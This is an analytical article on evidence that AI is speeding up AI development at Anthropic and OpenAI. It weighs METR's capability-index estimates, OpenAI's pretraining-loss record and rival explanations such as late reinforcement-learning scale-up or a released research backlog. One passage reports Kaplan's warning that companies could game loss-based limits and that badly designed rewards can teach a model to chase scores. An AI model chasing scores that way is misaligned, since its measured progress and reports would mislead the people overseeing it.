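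The main public evidence of a speed-up is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a series of LessWrong posts that replots METR's data, the new trend is about 29 points a year, so the old trend was about 15.

After weighing this alongside the redacted evidence, most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They said they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

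### How firm the doubling is

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The index also depends on an assumption about how difficulty is distributed across the benchmark tasks. If the hardest tasks are further apart in difficulty than the index assumes, solving a few more of them is a bigger improvement than the index shows. Brinsa reports that METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate under different assumptions, most of which fit the data about equally well.

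It is also hard to tell a faster trend from a single jump. Claude Mythos Preview, released to selected organizations in April 2026, scored far above Anthropic's earlier models. Among public models, that one jump could explain much of the change. METR also had scores for three unreleased models that finished training between July and October, and these scores make it more likely that the change is lasting. thezvi compares METR's 1.9 with Anthropic's earlier published estimate of about 1.7, which did not include the newest internal models.

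Even with the unreleased models, part of the gain could be a jump. dprkay drew a line with a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as the old one, and it also matched the data quite well. Starting the new trend ten weeks after the first version of Mythos made it 1.69 times as steep. Whether the gain came from a jump or a steeper trend matters for the next few years, because a jump from one larger family of models wouldn't make later progress faster, whereas a steeper trend might continue.

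The old rate could also be misleading. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the speedup was only 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate Anthropic's speedup, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do.

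METR also listed reasons why its estimate could be too low. Some growth rates had risen again shortly before the assessment ended, and AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. But Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that progress on benchmarks overstates progress on ordinary research, because benchmarks favor clear-cut tasks that a computer can grade. METR restricted itself to well-specified tasks, so its estimate could be too high for this reason.

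### What changed at Anthropic

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. This rules out one explanation, but it doesn't make hardware unimportant. Suppose that growing compute supplied half of the old rate of progress, as Davidson and Houlden think it did for the whole field, and continued at the same pace. For the total to reach 1.9 times the old rate, everything else must have advanced 2.8 times as fast as before:

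$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 2.8 = 1.9$$

Huge training runs were probably not responsible either. According to Jared Kaplan, most of the 2026 Claude models used less than 10²⁶ operations, and many used far less. That figure is a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. A few of the Claude models may have exceeded it, however, and the largest models probably had the most influence on the top of the index.

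METR's best guess is that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration as of October 2026. If the rate of progress rose by 90 percent, AI accounts for about 70 percentage points of that increase and everything else for about 20. METR called this judgment substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share.

Part of the evidence comes from interviews. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speedup. dprkay counted 11 researchers quoted in the public version, and two of them mentioned hiring.

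In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was double their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats the polls as very loose evidence.

A twelvefold gain in productivity would not make the company's models improve twelve times as fast, because research also needs computers. In the formula for labor and experiment compute, with equal weights, 12 times the labor gives 2.4 times the research if *ρ* is −0.5 and 3.5 times if *ρ* is 0. The 2.8 calculated above is between the two, so the polls and the benchmark trend are compatible. But we can't tell from them which value of *ρ* is right, or how soon a shortage of chips would limit further gains.

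The timing is harder to explain if AI was the main cause. METR thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025, when the trend changed. If AI's contribution then grew through 2026, the trend should have become steeper, unless the other factors faded at the same time. A straight trend since October 2025 is more consistent with a one-time change. But there are few models and the errors are large, so the trend could have steepened without this being visible in the data. dprkay guesses that progress was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and only recently reached twice the old rate.

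Anthropic's own estimates also rose during the year. In August, the company's public risk report put the speedup from AI at less than twofold. Brinsa reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic may already have crossed its early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research with the models it had on July 15.

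METR saw no significant bottleneck for the next 12 months in algorithms, data, or compute for training and experiments. Staff said that most of the acceleration came from AI helping people, but they saw some signs that AI would soon contribute more by itself. For these two reasons, METR thinks progress could accelerate further. However, its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and the details are redacted.

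### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining losses of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5. It measured them all on the same private text, taken from its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

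A scaling law would predict the opposite. Let *G* be the factor by which effective compute grows each year. With the corrected Chinchilla exponents, the reducible loss *L* − *E* is proportional to effective compute to the power −0.18. The yearly rate at which the loss falls is then

$$-\frac{dL}{dt} = 0.18\,\ln(G)\,(L - E)$$

If *G* stays the same, the loss falls more slowly as it approaches the floor, *E*, so for the fall to become seven times as fast, the logarithm of *G* must have grown more than sevenfold.

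OpenAI doesn't know where the floor is for its code, but we can try several values. The table takes the loss as about 0.90 in the slow period and 0.83 in the fast one, and solves for *G*:

| Assumed floor, *E* | Yearly growth in effective compute before February 2026 | After |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.15× | 2.8× |
| 0.5 | 1.4× | 14× |
| 0.6 | 1.5× | 43× |

Over the long run, the training compute of the field's largest models has grown about fivefold a year and better methods have contributed another 2.7-fold, for a combined gain of about 14-fold a year. With a floor of 0.5, OpenAI's progress in 2026 would be about normal, and the slow period before it would be unusual.

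This calculation is rough because the exponent comes from small models and general web text, and may differ for code. A smaller exponent would raise every growth rate in the table, so the fast period could still be exceptional. But the slow period looks odd under any of these assumptions, because OpenAI's computing power grew greatly during those years.

One possible explanation is that OpenAI used better methods to make its models cheaper instead of better at prediction. A new model that matches the old one's loss with a quarter of the compute is algorithmic progress, but it doesn't show up as better prediction. OpenAI may also have used its additional computers for other things, such as reinforcement learning and serving customers.

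OpenAI attributes the fast period mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only "in a smaller part" to automation. This fits what its researchers said about GPT-6 Astra, whose key pretraining ideas they credited entirely to people. OpenAI also says that AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of its most recent models.

OpenAI surveyed its researchers on what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, and their answers offer a rough check on the role of automation. The median answers were 30 percent of their team's compute and, in a separate question, 40 percent of its staff. If labor and compute have equal weights, losing that much compute would slow research by 16 or 17 percent, and losing that many staff would slow it by 23 or 24 percent, depending on whether *ρ* is 0 or −0.5. The answers imply that agents make research at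 OpenAI about 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast as it would be without them.

People may be bad at answering such questions, and a team can't fully adjust to new tools or lost staff in three months. Still, the result is well below the 1.7-fold speedup that METR's guess implies for AI at Anthropic, and far too small to make the loss fall seven times as fast. Automation looks like a minor cause of OpenAI's record so far.

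### What loss leaves out

OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, and wait at each limit until they can monitor their models better. Kaplan (2026) replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which publishes Anthropic's loss curve and explains why loss isn't enough. Developers measure loss before RL, so it doesn't reflect anything that later training adds.

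Kaplan's examples, such as GPT-4o and o3, have almost the same loss but very different AECI scores. According to IT之家, he said that a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. He also warned that companies could game the measure, and that a limit on pretraining might push them to rely more on RL, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores.

His figures also show how fast models can improve without better pretraining. OpenAI's models gained about 24 points a year between GPT-4o and o3, and Anthropic's three Sonnet models gained about 15 points a year over eight months. Gains after pretraining could therefore account for all of Anthropic's old trend. OpenAI's rate was also close to Anthropic's new trend of 29 points a year, even though AI agents weren't yet much help with research when OpenAI made those gains.

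An estimate for open-weight models, which anyone can download and test, suggests a more even split. Among open-weight models with the same loss, performance improves over time about half as fast as it does among the best open-weight models. If closed models are similar, about half of the progress comes from predicting text better and half from later training and longer reasoning. Kaplan's examples come from a period when loss hardly changed, so later training would naturally account for a larger share of the progress in them.

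These later gains come from all three of Bostrom's sources, because RL needs better methods and more compute, and lets a model gain knowledge from practice. Some of the gain also comes from an overhang, meaning existing compute that companies could shift to RL. Since early 2024, American companies have raised RL's share of their computing from roughly 5 percent to roughly 50 percent. That shift gave RL about ten times as much compute, on top of the growth in total compute, but companies can't repeat the tenfold increase because the share can't exceed 100 percent.

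### A late start in reinforcement learning

The blogger nostalgebraist thinks this kind of gain may explain Anthropic's speedup. In a reply to METR on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist points out that the Epoch Capabilities Index had already started rising faster in 2024, when reasoning models appeared. But that change came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their trend also became about twice as steep.

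OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, by about the same factor, and then progressed in a roughly straight line. If AI agents had caused Anthropic's change, which came second, the leading models overall might now be improving four times as fast as before 2024, but they aren't. Nobody thinks agents caused OpenAI's change, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. nostalgebraist therefore suggests that Anthropic may have got the same benefit from large-scale RL a year later.

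This is a serious alternative to METR's explanation, and it fits the observation that Anthropic's old rate may have been unusually low. It also explains why METR found a smaller speedup when it included other companies' models, since some of those companies had already made the gain by October 2025.

The RL explanation has two difficulties. Anthropic was already using RL to train reasoning models in February 2025, when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the delay would have to be in scaling up RL rather than in starting to use it. METR also had figures for training compute in each area and was confident that faster growth in compute wasn't the cause. That would seem to rule out a sudden expansion of RL, unless Anthropic moved compute from pretraining to RL while the total grew at its usual pace. The details that could settle this are not public. dprkay quotes one Anthropic researcher who preferred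 an explanation unrelated to AI, but Anthropic redacted the factor.

Late RL also can't explain what happened at OpenAI in 2026, because RL doesn't change pretraining loss. That record needs a separate explanation.

### Two years of research released together

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers one that needs no help from AI. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, according to this account, while its researchers kept finding better methods and the company kept getting more chips. When it solved the problems with large runs, it could use all of the stored improvements at once.

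The main evidence is a remark by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who described a model internally named Spud, from about March 2026, as the result of two years of research coming together. That date is very close to the bend in the loss record. The next large improvement, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed five or six months later. Outsiders usually estimate that the biggest training runs take three or four months, so there was time for a few overlapping runs, each larger than the last. gw doesn't claim this explanation is certain, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat and criticizes METR for leaving it out.

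The whole record supports the view that OpenAI had built up a backlog of unused methods and hardware. Assuming a loss floor of 0.5, effective compute grew about 34-fold between GPT-3.5 in late 2022 and a model with a loss of 0.76 in 2026, or 2.4-fold a year. A floor of 0.6 gives 3.4-fold a year. Both rates are far below the field's usual 14-fold a year, so the fast period hasn't made up for the slow one. The same doubts about the exponent apply here, but the pattern is what we would expect from a company catching up.

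The dates also make it unlikely that AI agents started the fall. In March 2026, OpenAI's agents still failed at most research tasks longer than two hours. Any model finished that month must have used earlier ideas, because people had to test them and then train the model. Agents could have helped much more with the models from later in the year, and OpenAI thinks they did.

The one-time gain from an overhang like this could still have lasting effects if the better pretraining makes the models much more useful as researchers, which could strengthen the feedback loop. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki thinks an avalanche of discoveries in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, is conceivable as soon as 2027. He points out that researchers have often missed simple insights for years, but that pretraining depends more on experiments than mathematics does.

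### A possible error in the measurement

According to thezvi, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's loss curve is an artifact of how the company measured it. thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI tested the models on only a small amount of text.

Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens, which thezvi mentions as another concern. If the new tokens were 5 percent longer on average, a model that predicted the text exactly as well as before would have a 5 percent higher loss per token (0.945 instead of 0.90, for example), because each token would contain more to predict. Without a correction, this could hide real progress between the two models. It would make the slow period look slower than it was, but it couldn't cause the rapid fall in 2026, long after the change.

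The test text might be a bigger problem, because it is code from OpenAI's own software. If newer models trained on more code like it, they could predict it better without being better at anything else. Microsoft's results give some evidence against this. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 model on the same text, using the same tokens, and got a loss of 0.819, close to that of the model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft presumably didn't train on OpenAI's private code, so a model can reach a similar loss without training on it.

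The results on open problems in mathematics are also hard to dismiss as a measurement artifact. They make it likely that something important improved, though they don't show that progress became exactly seven times as fast. A measurement error could therefore have exaggerated the bend without creating it. AECI might have errors of its own, since developers choose benchmarks based on what models can do and train models with benchmarks in mind.

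### What each explanation predicts

The explanations can be compared over the next year. The table starts from a trend of 29 AECI points a year at Anthropic and a loss of 0.76 at OpenAI. Its numbers are simple extrapolations, not forecasts by the people who proposed the explanations.

| Explanation | Anthropic's AECI gain in the next year | OpenAI's loss after a year |
|---|---|---|
| AI is increasingly speeding up research | about 40 points, or more | 0.60, or lower |
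| Large-scale RL arrived late at Anthropic | about 29 points, then less | no prediction |
| OpenAI released stored research and compute | no prediction | about 0.66, with the fall slowing |
| Measurement exaggerated the bend in OpenAI's loss | no prediction | a smaller bend on other texts |

The 40-point figure is based on the assumptions that AI now adds about 11 points a year at Anthropic (80 percent of the difference between the old and new trends) and that this contribution doubles. METR's evidence that staff get more help from each new model makes this plausible, but nobody has shown that the whole company's progress rises in proportion to that help.

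If starting large-scale RL late caused the speed-up, progress should probably continue at a steady 29 points, because OpenAI's trend stayed roughly straight after its own change. Progress could slow later because RL already takes up much of the available compute. Other companies that start large-scale RL late should also see a one-time speed-up, whether or not they use many AI agents.

The prediction of 0.66 assumes that OpenAI has used up its stored improvements, that effective compute then grows 14-fold a year, and that the floor is 0.5. With a floor of 0.6, the prediction would be 0.70. If OpenAI again stops scaling up pretraining, the loss could return to falling by only 0.02 a year. Extending the straight-line trend since February gives 0.60, and help from AI could push the loss lower.

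Pachocki expects new abilities to appear at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70. The loss would reach 0.69 in about five months if the recent trend continues, or in about eight if the catch-up explanation is right and the floor is 0.5. One new model is therefore unlikely to settle which is correct. Better evidence would be whether the loss falls by less each year, and whether the same bend appears on text from outside OpenAI.

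A deliberate slowdown could make these tests unreliable. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* describes Dario Amodei's appeal in September for companies to improve their models more slowly. If they do, a flatter trend won't show that the feedback loop is weak. Researchers would also need to know how much compute the companies used and how long they held models back.

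OpenAI may provide the clearest test of whether AI is speeding up research. It already gained from large-scale RL in 2024, so late adoption of RL couldn't explain another lasting acceleration in its benchmark scores. If its scores accelerate again after the stored pretraining improvements run out, and compute grows no faster than before, AI's contribution to research will be the most likely cause.
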